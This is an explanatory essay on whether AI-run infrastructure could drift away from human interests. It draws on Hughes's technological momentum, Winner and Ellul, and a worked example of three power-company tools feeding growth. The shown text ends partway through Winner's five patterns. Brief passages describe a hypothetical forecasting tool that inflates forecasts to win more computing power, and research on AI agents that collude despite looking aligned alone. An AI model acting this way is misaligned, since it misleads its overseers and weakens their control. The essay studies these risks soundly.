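# Can AI-run infrastructure come to serve itself rather than people?

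## What it means for a system to serve itself

Historians of technology call an electric grid, a railway or a telephone network a large technical system. The term covers the machines and also the companies that own them, the laws that govern them, the engineers who train for years to run them and the households that arrange their days around them. For decades, these historians and some philosophers have argued about a pattern in how such systems grow. Systems that people built for a purpose sometimes end up shaping the demand, the regulation and even the goals that were supposed to steer them.

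The argument has returned because AI now does some of the forecasting and planning inside such systems. The worry is that infrastructure run largely by AI could move away from what people want even if every AI system in it works as intended. Whether that is plausible depends partly on what it means for a system to "serve itself", which is an awkward phrase because a grid does not want anything.

### Large technical systems

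Scholars have never agreed on a strict definition of a large technical system. *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* (Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, 2018) instead lists attributes. These systems mix social and technical parts, operate on the scale of billions of dollars and whole regions, coordinate their parts towards some task, and come in many varieties, from sewers to telephone networks. Mature systems are also obdurate, meaning hard to change. The paper's electricity system includes coal mines, power plants and transmission lines, but also lenders, regulators, technical universities and the households that use the current.

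The American historian Thomas Hughes defined a system just as broadly. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (1991), he listed investment banks, regulatory agencies and "the weight of public opinion" as components of the electrical system, along with turbines and high-voltage grids.

If the system's boundary includes the regulator and the customers, nobody stands entirely outside it to judge whom the system serves. The boundary also moves when something that used to limit the system becomes part of it. For example, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg points out in the essay *Momentum* that large companies tend to buy up their smaller suppliers and try to control their workers' unions.

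### AI infrastructure and AI-run infrastructure

In politics and business, "AI infrastructure" usually means the data centres and chips that AI runs on and the power plants that supply them. The US executive order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* covers facilities that add more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand for AI work such as training, along with the transmission lines, gas pipelines and transformers they depend on. People plan all of this, with executives choosing the sites, banks lending the money and officials granting the permits.

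Infrastructure of any kind is AI-run if AI makes its operating and planning decisions. A water utility with almost no computing hardware on site could be AI-run, if software decided when to pump and where to lay the next main. A data centre that runs AI is AI infrastructure, but it is not AI-run if people designed and manage it. A system can be both, as when AI manages the grid that supplies its own data centres.

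The closest published definition comes from Nogay (2026), in *AI-Native Autonomous Infrastructure (ANAI)*, who sets three conditions. AI has to execute operating decisions without continuous human intervention, its performance has to improve through feedback, and it has to sit inside something like an energy grid, a logistics network or a financial system. AI that only advises a human operator falls short. Nogay scores the difference with an Autonomy Index, the average of four numbers between 0 and 1:

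AIx = (D + E + R + M) / 4

Here D is the share of operating decisions that go through without human override, E the extent to which the system carries them out on its own, R its ability to adjust in real time, and M its capacity to modify its own model. A separate coupling coefficient measures how deeply AI reaches into energy, data and physical equipment. Nogay gives an advanced smart grid 0.65 for autonomy and 0.75 for coupling, for a product of 0.49, but these figures are illustrations rather than measurements.

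All four terms in the index can describe how a system is run, so a grid could score highly on each while people still decided what to build next. That gap matters here because a grid grows through decisions to build. An AI that balances load every second but has no influence over new plants can make a grid more efficient or less reliable, but it cannot by itself make the grid bigger. AI's role in both running and expanding grids is still limited. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) describes utilities that use it to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that the Texas grid operator ERCOT is working with MIT on machine learning for planning new grid connections.

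### Three degrees of self-service

A system has no wishes, so only its behaviour can show whether it serves itself, and to what degree.

The mildest way a system can serve itself is to resist change. Sovacool and colleagues give the example of Eskom, South Africa's state-owned electricity monopoly. A government programme launched in 2011 procured more than 5,000 megawatts from independent producers, and bid prices for solar and onshore wind fell by more than half in three years. Eskom delayed and resisted signing the purchase agreements, so its established way of working held up cheaper power.

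A system goes further when it grows beyond the need people built it to meet. Stephen Bessasparis, an energy consultant, describes an American example in *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). Electricity demand in the Pacific Northwest had risen 7% a year for twenty years, nearly quadrupling. Forecasters expected this growth to continue, and the Washington Public Power Supply System began building five nuclear plants. The energy shocks of the mid-1970s ended the trend. The utility finished only one plant, and in 1983 it announced that it could not pay $2.25 billion in bonds. Some customers in the region still pay for the unfinished reactors through their monthly bills.

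At the highest degree, the system changes the need itself. In Feenberg's example, private motoring in America led to remote suburbs and the dismantling of public transport, until daily life in most American cities required a car. Sovacool and colleagues observe something similar on a smaller scale in utilities. Once new customers depend on an enlarged network, its operators can push them to change their habits so that they use more or bring in more profit.

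The last degree is the hardest to judge because it leaves no independent measure of what people need. Anyone could see that a plan for five reactors was too big by comparing it with the electricity people were using. That comparison isn't possible for suburban drivers, who do need cars, but whose streets were laid out on the assumption that they would have them.

None of the degrees is bad in itself. Engineers resist changes to a grid partly because careless changes cause blackouts. Spare capacity is useful when demand surges. In August 2020, a heat wave pushed Californian demand above planning targets, and grid operators ordered cuts that left nearly half a million people without power. Most inventions also change what people need, and very few people needed a telephone before their neighbours had one.

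### An invented power company

A system could reach the highest degree without anyone intending it. Suppose a power company uses one AI tool to forecast demand, another to plan new plants and a third to set prices. Demand starts at 100 units.

The forecasting tool adds 5% to its best estimate because its engineers trained it to treat a low forecast as a worse mistake than a high one. They did so because a shortage costs the company far more than a surplus. The margin may be exactly right. If actual demand scatters around the estimate in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5%, a plant built 5% above the estimate will be large enough about 84% of the time and too small about 16% of the time. That size is the cheapest choice when each missing unit costs the company roughly five times as much as each idle one.

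The planning tool raises capacity to match the forecast of 105 units. The pricing tool, whose job is to keep the plants busy, discounts until customers buy all 105. In the next round the forecasting tool correctly measures demand at 105 and adds its 5%. The planning tool raises capacity to 110.25 units, and the pricing tool sells them all. After ten rounds demand is 100 × 1.05¹⁰, or about 163.

None of the tools had growth as a goal, and nobody at the company decided that the region should use 63% more electricity. An inspector who tested the tools one at a time would find that the forecasting tool made prudent forecasts, the planning tool followed its instructions, and the sales tool sold competently.

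In this example, the padding in the forecast leads to continuing growth only because the pricing tool turns surplus capacity into sales, which the next forecast counts as ordinary demand. Without the tool, demand stays at 100, every forecast is 105, and the company stops expanding once it owns a little more plant than it uses. If the tool's discounts fill even half of the spare capacity, demand grows by 2.5% a round and reaches 128 after ten rounds.

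There is good evidence for the first step in the example. *The Billion-Dollar Costs of Forecasting Electricity Demand*, an analysis by the US energy nonprofit RMI from the years when American demand was flat, found that planners had over-forecast demand by about one percentage point for each year ahead, which makes a ten-year forecast more than 10% too high. RMI blamed the same lopsided risk as in the example, and added that regulated utilities have a motive the example leaves out, because they earn an approved return on what they build even if the plant hardly runs.

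Ordinary error also explains some of the excess. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study *Long term load forecasting accuracy in electric utility integrated resource planning* reviewed forecasts that twelve western US utilities made in the mid-2000s. Most of the utilities had overestimated demand, and a key reason was that they expected too much economic growth.

The later steps are weaker. In the Washington case, demand did not follow capacity, and the expansion collapsed. Discounts are also hard to sustain. If the company must cut its price by about 9% to sell each extra 5%, after ten rounds the price is down to about 38% of where it started. Unless costs fall nearly as fast, the company runs out of money or finds somebody else to pay, and in either case people will probably notice before the tenth round.

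Even if the loop ran to completion, 163 units would not prove harm. The customers willingly bought the extra electricity at the discounted price because they thought it was worth the money, and perhaps they used it to heat a cold room. If larger plants made power cheaper to produce, and the savings paid for the discounts, the company has supplied people with more of something they like at a lower price, which is what most of them would hope for from a power company.

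Showing harm would require evidence beyond the sales figures. Households that cannot switch supplier may have paid for discounts that went to factories. People downwind of the new plants may have breathed the smoke without buying any of the electricity. Customers who removed their gas boilers while electricity was cheap have fewer choices when the discounts end, so their later purchases are weaker evidence of what they would have wanted at the start.

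### Drift and misaligned agents

From here on, "drift" means a lasting change in an institution's behaviour that nobody decided on and that moves it away from what the people it affects want. If the power company's directors had studied the growth curve and approved it, the growth would be a policy, good or bad, rather than drift, and the public would know whom to blame. The people affected include more than the company's customers. The growth meets half of the definition because nobody decided on it, but whether it runs against what those people want is still unknown.

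Political scientists often use "drift" in nearly the opposite sense, to describe incumbents who hold on to the status quo while the world around them changes. In both senses, the change happens without a vote or a public dispute.

A misaligned agent is a single AI system that pursues goals its designers or users did not intend. The power company would have one if its forecasting tool had learned, say, that high forecasts bring it more computing power, and inflated them for that reason. The company would then need to retrain or replace the tool. In the original example, replacing the tool would not help, because a new one trained on the same penalties would add the same 5%. The company would have to change the penalties, or stop treating discounted sales as evidence of need.

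The distinction is now common in the literature on AI risk. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses "alignment" for how well a system satisfies what humans want, and applies the term to economies and states as well as to AI systems. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. One way this can happen, as with the power company, is that the goals of the parts stop adding up to the goal of the whole.

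The three tools at the power company only pass numbers to one another, without colluding or evolving. Other accounts of how a system could come to serve itself assume more. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes agents that look aligned in isolation but settle into collusion after repeatedly communicating and dealing with each other. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) considers how selection might eliminate concern for humans if AI agents allocated most resources and their preferences could evolve, much as competition already favours some business practices that do nothing for human welfare.

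Regulators therefore need to do more than approve each AI system separately. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, argues that tests of safety, accuracy and fairness suit AI as a tool, but that once other organisations have arranged their work around it and cannot easily replace it, someone also has to examine dependency, concentration and lock-in.

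### Path dependence

Lock-in is a form of path dependence, in which past decisions and events narrow later choices. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, illustrates path dependence with railway gauges, the distance between the rails. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory did much to make one of them the standard. Early leads can also narrow choices in markets. *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth* (2025), drawing on work by Arthur, explains that a network becomes more useful to each user as others join, so a slight early advantage can grow into a near-monopoly.

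Path dependence makes a direction hard to reverse, but the direction may still be a good one. A common rail gauge, for example, serves passengers very well. At the power company, path dependence means that switching off the pricing tool after round ten would not bring demand back to 100, because the plants would still be standing and customers would have bought appliances to suit them.

### Four positions

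Scholars disagree about how far real systems come to serve themselves, and whether AI would push them further in that direction. Hughes held that mature systems acquire technological momentum, a tendency to keep growing in their established direction, but that political and social forces continue to shape them. Langdon Winner and Jacques Ellul went further, arguing that people come to adjust their goals to the technical means available, which Winner called reverse adaptation. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states have served people largely because they needed people to function, and that AI could gradually remove that dependence. Sceptics such as Jedlička answer that those who stand to lose will organise and fight back long before this process is complete.

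## Hughes: systems gain momentum but do not become autonomous

Thomas Hughes trained as an engineer and then as a historian of European diplomacy. *Thomas P. Hughes*, a set of memorials from the Society for the History of Technology, credits him with much of that field's vocabulary. One of his terms was "technological momentum", which he said a mature system gains from its mass of equipment, skills, organisations and interests.

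Hughes worked on the idea of technological momentum for 25 years and changed his mind about part of it. Shields (2007), in *Theory and Practice in the Study of Technological Systems*, traces the idea from a 1969 article about German synthetic petrol to a 1994 essay called "Technological Momentum". In the article, a company seems to be driven by a power that it neither understands nor controls. By 1987, in "The Evolution of Large Technological Systems", Hughes was insisting that even old and consolidated systems never become autonomous. He came to believe that people can still change a large system even when it puts strong pressure on them. Most of his evidence for this pressure comes from the history of electricity supply.

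### Builders and lagging parts

Sovacool and colleagues list five overlapping phases in Hughes's account of a system's life: invention, expansion, growth, momentum and style. Style is the local character a system takes on where people build it. In the mid-1980s American Heritage interview *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, Hughes gave the example of the small European car of the 1950s, which suited countries with expensive petrol and a tax on horsepower.

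Different people lead a system as its main problems change. Hughes (1989) describes this pattern in American electricity supply in *The System Must Be First*, a chapter of *American Genesis*. Inventors such as Thomas Edison led while the hard problems were technical, managers took over when they were organisational, and financiers followed when the main difficulty was raising enough money for regional networks.

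Hughes called the most effective of these people system builders. A system builder assembles machines, companies, laws and money into one working whole, and moves freely between them to solve problems. Hughes's main example is Samuel Insull, who arrived from England in 1881 to be Edison's secretary and took over a small Chicago electricity company in 1892. Insull's engineers brought in steam turbines, which concentrated much more power in one station than the piston engines they replaced, so each station needed a larger area to serve. Insull therefore used his political influence to widen the company's franchise in Chicago. He also called for the state, rather than cities and counties, to regulate electricity supply, which let the company expand as far as the borders of Illinois. Investors trusted him and lent at low interest, which made the electricity cheaper. By the mid-1920s his companies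 supplied about an eighth of the gas and electricity that Americans used.

The regulatory step is odd because regulators are supposed to be an outside check on a company, and here the company's head had asked for the kind of regulator that suited its turbines.

The daily work of system builders and their engineers depends on what Hughes called the reverse salient, the component of a growing system that has fallen behind the others and holds them back. For Edison it was the light-bulb filament, which burned out too quickly for the rest of his lighting system to be of much use. Hughes took the image from a college lecture on the battle of Verdun, although Shields had trouble finding military historians who use it. Hughes preferred it to "bottleneck" because a front line is uneven along its whole length, and a section can only be behind in relation to the sections beside it.

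Improving one part of a system often leaves another part lagging. Hughes gives the example of the gyrocompass, which Elmer Sperry and other inventors introduced shortly before the First World War. Wooden sailing ships had not needed one, but shipbuilders then switched to iron hulls and installed electric motors, both of which disturbed the magnetic compass. Naval guns had also gained range, so a small compass error could cause a wide miss. A gyrocompass works from the earth's rotation, so magnetism does not affect it.

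Hughes generalised from this case that as long as engineers keep improving some parts of a system, they keep causing malfunctions in others, which keeps inventors busy. In *Networks of Power*, his 1983 book on electrification, he went further and argued that this continual repair work helped drive the system. If he was right, a growing system largely determines what the talented people around it work on. They may well be solving real problems, as Sperry was, but the system's own growth has created those problems.

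Most inventions that correct a reverse salient are what Hughes called conservative, meaning they keep the existing system going. Radical inventions start new systems, and established firms often have no place for them. Hughes told American Heritage about a friend, a major inventor, whose employer wanted to free him from its bureaucracy, so it encouraged him to leave and then paid for his independent workshop.

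### Why power companies went looking for demand

Reverse salients explain where engineers direct their effort, but not why a system grows, since engineers can keep repairing a system without making it bigger. Hughes's best explanation of growth is based on the costs of a power station.

Electricity companies could not store their product cheaply, so they had to own enough generators to meet the highest demand of the year. In Chicago that peak came on a cold December evening, when people had switched on their lights while the factories and trams were still running. Much of the equipment stood idle overnight, but the company still paid interest on it.

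The load factor measures how well a company uses its equipment. It is a plant's average use divided by its peak use over the same period. For example, a 10-megawatt station might have fixed costs, mostly interest, of $1 million a year. If demand peaks at 10 megawatts but averages 2.5, the load factor is 25%. The station sells 21.9 million kilowatt-hours over the year's 8,760 hours, at a fixed cost of about 4.6 cents each. If average demand rises to 5 megawatts while the peak stays the same, the load factor rises to 50%, and the same equipment sells twice as much electricity at a fixed cost of about 2.3 cents per kilowatt-hour.

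This arithmetic makes some sales worthwhile even at a low price. Suppose fuel costs 1 cent per kilowatt-hour and the station's load factor is 25%. A chemical works offers to buy another 21.9 million kilowatt-hours a year, all outside the evening peak, for 2 cents each, far below the average cost of 5.6 cents. After paying for the fuel, the company has $219,000 left towards its fixed costs. Accepting the offer therefore benefits the other customers, because the amount they must cover falls from 4.6 to about 3.6 cents per kilowatt-hour.

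Insull charted demand over the day and set out to fill the periods of low demand, which he called valleys. Chemical plants were ideal customers because they needed few workers and could run all night. He lowered prices repeatedly, advertised, and in 1909 opened an "Electric Shop" to sell appliances to households and motors to factories. Hughes described this as social manipulation, and added that American consumers seemed pleased with it when it brought them new gadgets.

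Utilities also had a reason to cover more territory. Suppose two towns each have an average demand of 4 megawatts and a peak of 10. Two separate companies would need 20 megawatts of plant in total, and each would have a load factor of 40%. If one town is busiest at noon and the other at dusk, their combined peak might be only 14 megawatts. One company serving both would need 6 megawatts less plant, and its load factor would be 57%. The essay *Momentum* gives the same reason for grids that span continents. Hughes thought people were too quick to attribute such growth to greed or the wish for a monopoly. A public utility with no shareholders would save just as much.

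Filling valleys in demand does not itself require new plant, however, and a company could in principle stop once its generators were busy around the clock. But new demand does not always fall in the hours it was meant to fill. American utilities had promoted appliances to even out their load, and after the Second World War air conditioners created a new peak on hot summer days. A company has to build new plant to meet such a peak, and that plant is also idle for some hours.

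The pricing tool at the invented power company is a cruder version of Insull's policy, which was far more sustainable because lower costs paid for the lower prices. Insull's policy is therefore a better model of how a system might generate its own demand for decades, and is harder to object to. Hughes noticed the same pressure in other industries where interest on equipment is a large share of costs, including airlines, telephones and, as early as 1989, computer networks.

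### Mass, speed and direction

In *Networks of Power*, Hughes compared a system's momentum to that of a moving body. A system's mass is its machines, buildings and other physical equipment, its speed is its rate of growth, and its direction is its goals. In 1987 he counted organisations as part of the mass too. In his 1994 essay he named four things that build momentum: acquired skill and knowledge, single-purpose machines and processes, enormous physical structures, and bureaucracy.

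The skills are the least visible of these, and *The System Must Be First* gives some idea of their scale. American colleges produced about 100 engineering graduates a year in 1870 and 4,300 by the First World War. The country had 45,000 engineers in 1900 and 230,000 in 1930. Most of the new electrical and chemical engineers went to work for large manufacturers, which also hired their professors as consultants, gave equipment to their laboratories and influenced what they taught. A professor of chemical engineering wrote in 1928 that employers, not the colleges, ultimately decided the curriculum. Someone who has spent years learning to design turbines has good reasons to want more of them built, and can argue for them without being told to.

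Large structures attract plans in a similar way. Hughes compared the dam at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, to a magnetic field because over the years it attracted projects suited to it.

He also thought that setting goals mattered more in a young system than in an old one, where momentum supplies the direction. Managers of a mature system can work hard for years towards a goal that nobody has reconsidered. Political scientists call this drift, and it means a system serves people badly if it keeps the same goals after their wishes change.

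### Young systems and old ones

Hughes developed the idea of momentum partly to settle an argument between technological determinists and social constructionists. Determinists believe that technology is the ultimate cause of social change, a view Hughes encountered as an engineering student, when his professors dismissed politics as irrational and irrelevant. Constructionists believe that social groups decide what a technology becomes. Their standard example is the late nineteenth-century bicycle. Racers, tourists, women and elderly men had different problems, and makers built different machines for them. No design was best overall, and the relative power of the groups decided which one survived.

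Hughes argued that each school is right about a different stage of a system's development. Social constructionists describe young systems well, when several designs are still possible and little money or training depends on any of them. For example, according to *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system*, an account of the 1983 book, Hughes gave good reason to think that the losing technology in the early contest between direct and alternating current could have won with suitable breakthroughs. Determinists better describe mature systems, which shape society more than society shapes them. Hughes's example in the 1994 essay was EBASCO, an American holding company for electric utilities. Society shaped it at first, but by the 1920s the influence ran mostly the other way, and Hughes thought that only an event as large as the Great Depression could break or deflect its power.

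London shows how strongly politics can shape a system. Hughes reports that early in the twentieth century, greater London had 65 electricity companies and 70 small power stations, which supplied current at ten different frequencies. British engineers were as good as any and knew what was wrong. Since 1882, Parliament had passed laws that kept electricity supply within the boundaries of parishes, vestries and counties. The engineers' professional body complained that these boundaries were mostly medieval and had nothing to do with economics. But the British valued their local governments and realized that a parish could neither regulate nor buy out a company whose wires ran through a dozen other parishes.

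That control left Londoners with high costs and low use, while Chicago had a single system with a high load factor. In *Networks of Power*, Hughes titles his chapters on the two cities "Chicago: The Dominance of Technology" and "London: The Primacy of Politics". So people can keep a system within limits they have chosen, but they may be worse supplied than people elsewhere as a result.

The London case also suggests that the difference between "young" and "old" systems may be one of consolidation rather than age. Electricity supply there was decades old, but politics still dominated it, and London lacked a single large organisation with the money, staff and political weight to change the rules. If so, a new system that grew and consolidated very quickly could begin shaping society within a few years, before the public had much chance to shape it.

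### From ammonia to petrol

Hughes first used the idea of momentum to explain a contract. In December 1933, less than a year after Hitler became chancellor, the German chemical company IG Farben agreed to supply the state with petrol made from coal. After the war, prosecutors at Nuremberg used the contract as a basis for a charge of conspiracy, which the tribunal did not uphold. Hughes wanted to draw attention to what had been happening in the company's plants since before the First World War, rather than to refute the charge.

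The first step was making ammonia. The chemical firm BASF, which later merged into Farben, developed the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia by combining nitrogen from the air with hydrogen at high pressure over a catalyst. During the war the company expanded production enormously. Through this work its staff learned to make large amounts of hydrogen cheaply from coal, run equipment at very high pressures and work with catalysts. Shields quotes Hughes as saying that this gave them a technique for solving problems and a style of engineering that outlasted the war.

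After the First World War, BASF still had plants and specialists on a wartime scale. In the early 1920s its chemists found that similar equipment could make methanol by combining hydrogen with carbon monoxide instead of nitrogen.

Petrol came next. Germany had plenty of coal but hardly any oil, and Stranges (1984), in *Friedrich Bergius and the Rise of the German Synthetic Fuel Industry*, describes the wish for a secure fuel supply as the motive for the whole field. The chemist Friedrich Bergius had already shown that hydrogen under high pressure could turn coal into oil. But Stranges explains that Bergius's process yielded relatively little petrol, and that of low quality, because he had not investigated how different catalysts affected the reaction and did everything in one step. Catalysts and high pressure were what BASF's people knew best. At their Leuna plant, they remedied both faults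 in 1925 and 1926 and took over commercial development.

By late 1929 Leuna was producing 70,000 tons of petrol a year, which disappointed the executives. Output reached 100,000 tons by 1931, but by then the Depression had ruined the market and drillers had found a huge new oil field in East Texas. Import duties protected the German product, and a Berlin newspaper complained that drivers were paying for "enormous wrong investments", according to a trial document in the Mazal Library. The Nazi press also attacked the synthetic fuel programme, according to the tribunal's judgment, in the same library. But once in power, the Nazis wanted fuel for rearmament, and Farben wanted Leuna to survive. Hughes concluded that the technology had "hung heavily upon the corporation" and contributed to its decision to cooperate with them.

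BASF started with people and equipment for high-pressure chemistry, rather than with a need for petrol, and went from one product to the next looking for other uses for them. Hughes distinguished a drive to produce, which came from the plant, from a drive to create, which came from the chemists and engineers. Both drives remained when the Depression took away the customers. A government with plans for war then paid for what the company could do when no ordinary market would.

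This is only one case, and Hughes picked it knowing how it ended. A fair test would also count the companies that dismissed their specialists when the work ran out, but those cases get less attention. Several other causes also favored signing the contract in 1933. Farben had spent a great deal of money at Leuna, and a company run entirely by accountants might have signed to protect that investment. The state's demand for fuel might also have been enough without any push from the engineers.

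The historian Peter Hayes, who later wrote a book on Farben, believes his own account supersedes Hughes's article, though he still calls the article excellent and path-breaking. Hayes's *Carl Bosch and Carl Krauch* describes two scientists and executives who shared the same technical interests but came to represent opposite views of the German economy under the Nazis. Krauch served the regime and Bosch opposed it, although Bosch's work made it easier for the Nazis to recruit the chemical industry. Momentum may explain why Farben had something the Nazis wanted, but it can't explain why Krauch went along and Bosch resisted. Hayes also cites evidence that Farben had still not recovered its fuel costs by 1945, so if the contract was a rescue, it failed.

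The same process achieved much less in other countries. Companies took coal hydrogenation to many of them, but Science History Institute's *Not Counting Chemistry* notes that it never became a global enterprise. German plants produced 18 million tons of fuel by hydrogenation between 1939 and 1945, according to *Fischer-Tropsch Synthesis, Catalysts and Catalysis*, and then the Allies banned the process. Many engineers elsewhere had the skill to use the technology, but it seems to have also needed a state that would buy the fuel at any price, which they lacked.

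### The limit Hughes set

Some readers took the 1969 article for determinism, and Hughes spent much of his later work correcting them. He came to attribute momentum to the whole system, including people who can change their minds, rather than to the technology. In 1987 he wrote that the apparent autonomy of the great electricity systems between the wars had been deceptive, since difficult reverse salients arose in the 1950s and slowed their momentum. He ended his 1994 essay by remarking that technological momentum, "like physical momentum, is not irresistible", and mentioned car makers, whom public pressure forced to build cleaner and more efficient vehicles.

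Hughes did not think redirecting a system was easy. In *Networks of Power* he warned that if people change only the technical components, these may revert to their earlier form because the organisations and habits around them have not changed. The invented power company would have this trouble if it replaced only its forecasting tool. On Hughes's view, changing how a system behaves means changing what its staff learn, what its lenders expect and what its regulators reward, possibly several of these at once.

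### Is momentum an explanation?

Explaining a system's growth by its momentum is circular if the only sign of momentum is that the system keeps growing. *The Technological Infrastructure of Science*, a commentary on several philosophers, makes this complaint by asking what accounts for a system's partial independence from the culture around it, and whether power or politics might be the real answer. Shields mentions Buchanan (1991, *Theory and narrative in the history of technology*) as another critic who doubted that momentum explains much. Other sceptics object that the metaphor hides the choices of particular people.

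Hughes's comparison with physics has a further problem. A body's momentum is its mass multiplied by its speed, and Hughes defined speed as growth, so a system that has stopped growing should have no momentum, however hard it is to change. Yet he often used the word to mean resistance to change. Shields runs into this problem when he tries to make the idea more precise with a "momentum profile" of American air travel. He rates its momentum as large, but says in the same line that it has very limited potential for further growth.

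So "momentum" covers both resistance to change and continued expansion, which need different explanations. Loans to repay and a trained staff make a power station hard to close, but they don't give anyone a reason to build a second one.

The objection is much weaker against the mechanisms Hughes described than against the name he gave them. An outsider can calculate load factor before a company expands and use it to make predictions that could turn out wrong. Companies with expensive equipment and a product they can't store should pursue off-peak customers harder than companies that can store their product, and they should do so less as storage becomes cheap. The BASF story suggests a looser prediction, that specialists without enough work will move into closely related products rather than distant ones. Hughes did not test either prediction across many companies.

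If AI ran the system, some of these sources of momentum might weaken and others would remain. The drive to create at BASF came from chemists and engineers with careers and pride in their craft, and it might weaken if software did their work. The pressure from load factor would remain, because the owners of an idle plant owe the same interest whether people or AI systems run it.

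## Winner and Ellul: large systems reshape the ends they were built for

Hughes believed people could redirect a mature system, though with difficulty. The American political theorist Langdon Winner was less sure they would still want to, because a large system can change what people want from it.

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), Winner argues that people want things and make decisions at every step, but he compares them to a driver who has less say over where the car goes than we usually assume. He does not claim, as the title might suggest, that machines have minds of their own.

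Winner thinks people in large systems rarely follow the sequence we usually assume, in which they pick a goal, choose a tool, use it, and judge the result by the goal. This is partly because most people meet such a system at only one point. A household that switches on a lamp, for example, had no part in choosing the fuel or designing the grid. Winner calls this limited involvement "utilization" and reserves "use" for people who take part in the whole process.

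### Ellul's technique

Winner took much of his argument from Jacques Ellul, a French historian and sociologist. In *The Technological Society* (1964; first published in French in 1954), Ellul extends the word "technique" beyond machinery to every method that people have worked out rationally for the sake of efficiency, including methods of propaganda, vocational guidance and sport.

Ellul argued that as people acquire more powerful means, they lose sight of their ends. He wrote that the aims of technology had been clear enough a century and a half earlier but had since faded. People still talked about happiness and justice, but they assumed everyone knew what these were and put their effort into comparing methods. He also doubted that experts could recover the ends by studying human needs scientifically, because they would have to leave out whatever they could not measure and would end up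 with a picture of human beings that suited their methods.

In a passage that Winner quotes, Ellul denies that people choose between techniques. He argues that someone who always picks the most efficient method is only recording results, and that "a machine could effect the same operation." If Ellul was right, handing such decisions to AI would change very little. But officials may also have been weighing things that no efficiency measure recorded, such as whether a neighbourhood would put up with a substation, and these could be lost if AI made the decisions.

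Winner learned a great deal from Ellul but did not trust him as a theorist. Ellul treats planning and public opinion, which might seem able to restrain technique, as products of it. Winner objected that nothing could count against such a theory. He therefore tried to turn Ellul's vision into narrower claims about how large systems behave.

### The means need means of their own

The narrower claims start from what Winner calls the technological imperative, the idea that anyone who chooses a means to an end must also supply everything that means needs to work. A car is useless without fuel, roads and repair shops. Heart transplants created a demand for donor hearts, which then became scarce.

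These requirements can reinforce one another. Winner quotes the historian David Landes on how textile machines created a demand for steam engines and coal during the industrial revolution. The machines and engines needed iron, and making iron took more coal. Moving these goods required railways and steamships, which needed still more iron and fuel. Each step made sense to the people who took it, but none of them chose the whole sequence.

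The requirements also include laws, money and trained people. Winner finds traces of the imperative in tax laws, subsidies, rights of way and foreign policy. Once people depend on a system, meeting its requirements becomes a moral matter too. If a town heats its homes with electricity, someone who opposes a new power station can seem to oppose warm homes.

Winner admits that this is not unique to technology. Having a child also commits people to a long series of things they did not foresee. And an imperative by itself does not change the original goal. A town that wanted electric light still gets it, but it also gets a coal mine it had not thought about.

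### From requirement to goal

Winner uses the term "reverse adaptation" for changing ends to fit the available means. A general wish to get about becomes a wish to own a car, and a wish to talk to distant friends becomes a need for a telephone. Someone who wants a car or needs a telephone also has a stake in the network behind it. Winner remarks that he votes for Consolidated Edison, the New York utility, every time he switches on his electric typewriter.

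This is how the imperative leads to reverse adaptation. People support whatever the system requires because they depend on its service, and after a while they describe their need in terms of the service. They then no longer see other ways of meeting the original need as solutions. A planner who hears that people need cars will probably build roads, although some of those people might have been just as happy with shops closer to home.

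Measurement can have the same effect. In the 1970s, American universities relied on a multiple-choice entrance exam that a computer could mark. The exam was supposed to measure what schools taught, but schools were starting to teach to the test. Because it did not test writing, teachers warned that schools would stop valuing writing, according to an official of the organisation that ran the exam.

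Winner's grimmer example is the American bombing of North Vietnam. In 1966 the Institute for Defense Analyses studied the bombing and found that it had no measurable direct effect on the North's ability to support the war in the South. Intelligence staff had counted the bridges and railway tracks destroyed, but had not systematically asked how this damage affected the North's ability or will to fight. The institute's analysts noticed this mistake, but then recommended a barrier of new sensors and weapons. They expected the enemy to overcome it and the United States to keep improving it.

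### Why planners have reason to fear independent goals

Winner thinks that, apart from habit and dependence, the people who run a large system have a practical reason to change its ends. The system depends on fuel, parts and customers that they do not control, and an interruption anywhere can be very expensive. They therefore plan, which for Winner means both forecasting what they need and gaining enough control to be sure of getting it. The voters and customers who set the system's goals also create uncertainty, and a change of goals can do as much damage as a missed delivery.

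Suppose a company needs eight years to build a power station and 30 more to repay the loan. With elections every four years, about nine will fall within that time. If each has a one in ten chance of producing a government that closes the station early, the station has about a 39% chance of surviving all nine. A contract that binds later governments would improve those odds, and so would a public that had come to rely on the station, but better turbines would not. Even a manager who has nothing against elections and wants only to repay the loan has good reason to pursue both the contract and the public's reliance.

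Winner's basic hypothesis is that beyond a certain level of development, a system can no longer accommodate "freely articulated, strongly asserted purposes". The people running it start to treat its goals as something they must secure, like the system's other supplies.

They could instead build something that needs less certainty. If the company's station took two years to build and eight to pay for itself, it would face only two elections, with an 81% chance of surviving both. Winner recognises that a society whose large systems could not plan would move to a different sort of technology. He expects strong resistance, because most people think technology can only move forward or backward, and they see smaller systems as a move backward.

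### Five patterns

Winner lists five patterns of reverse adaptation. He writes as if systems had wishes, but explains that he means the behaviour of a whole made up of people and equipment. In his examples, the actors are executives, agency heads and lobbyists.

A large system can become independent of the market, which is supposed to let customers decide what companies produce. Winner follows the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who described how large firms buy up their suppliers, grow big enough to dictate prices, or fix prices and quantities years ahead by contract. The most dependable contracts were with the state. Galbraith's examples included General Motors and U.S. Steel.

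They can also influence the politicians and regulators who set a system's rules. Winner mentions that Standard Oil spent money to fight pollution laws, and that the federal food regulator habitually let companies use untested additives. Insull acted more openly when he asked for state regulation of electricity. Winner thinks the best examples are public bodies such as the Army Corps of Engineers, which has no shareholders to enrich but could largely write its own orders.

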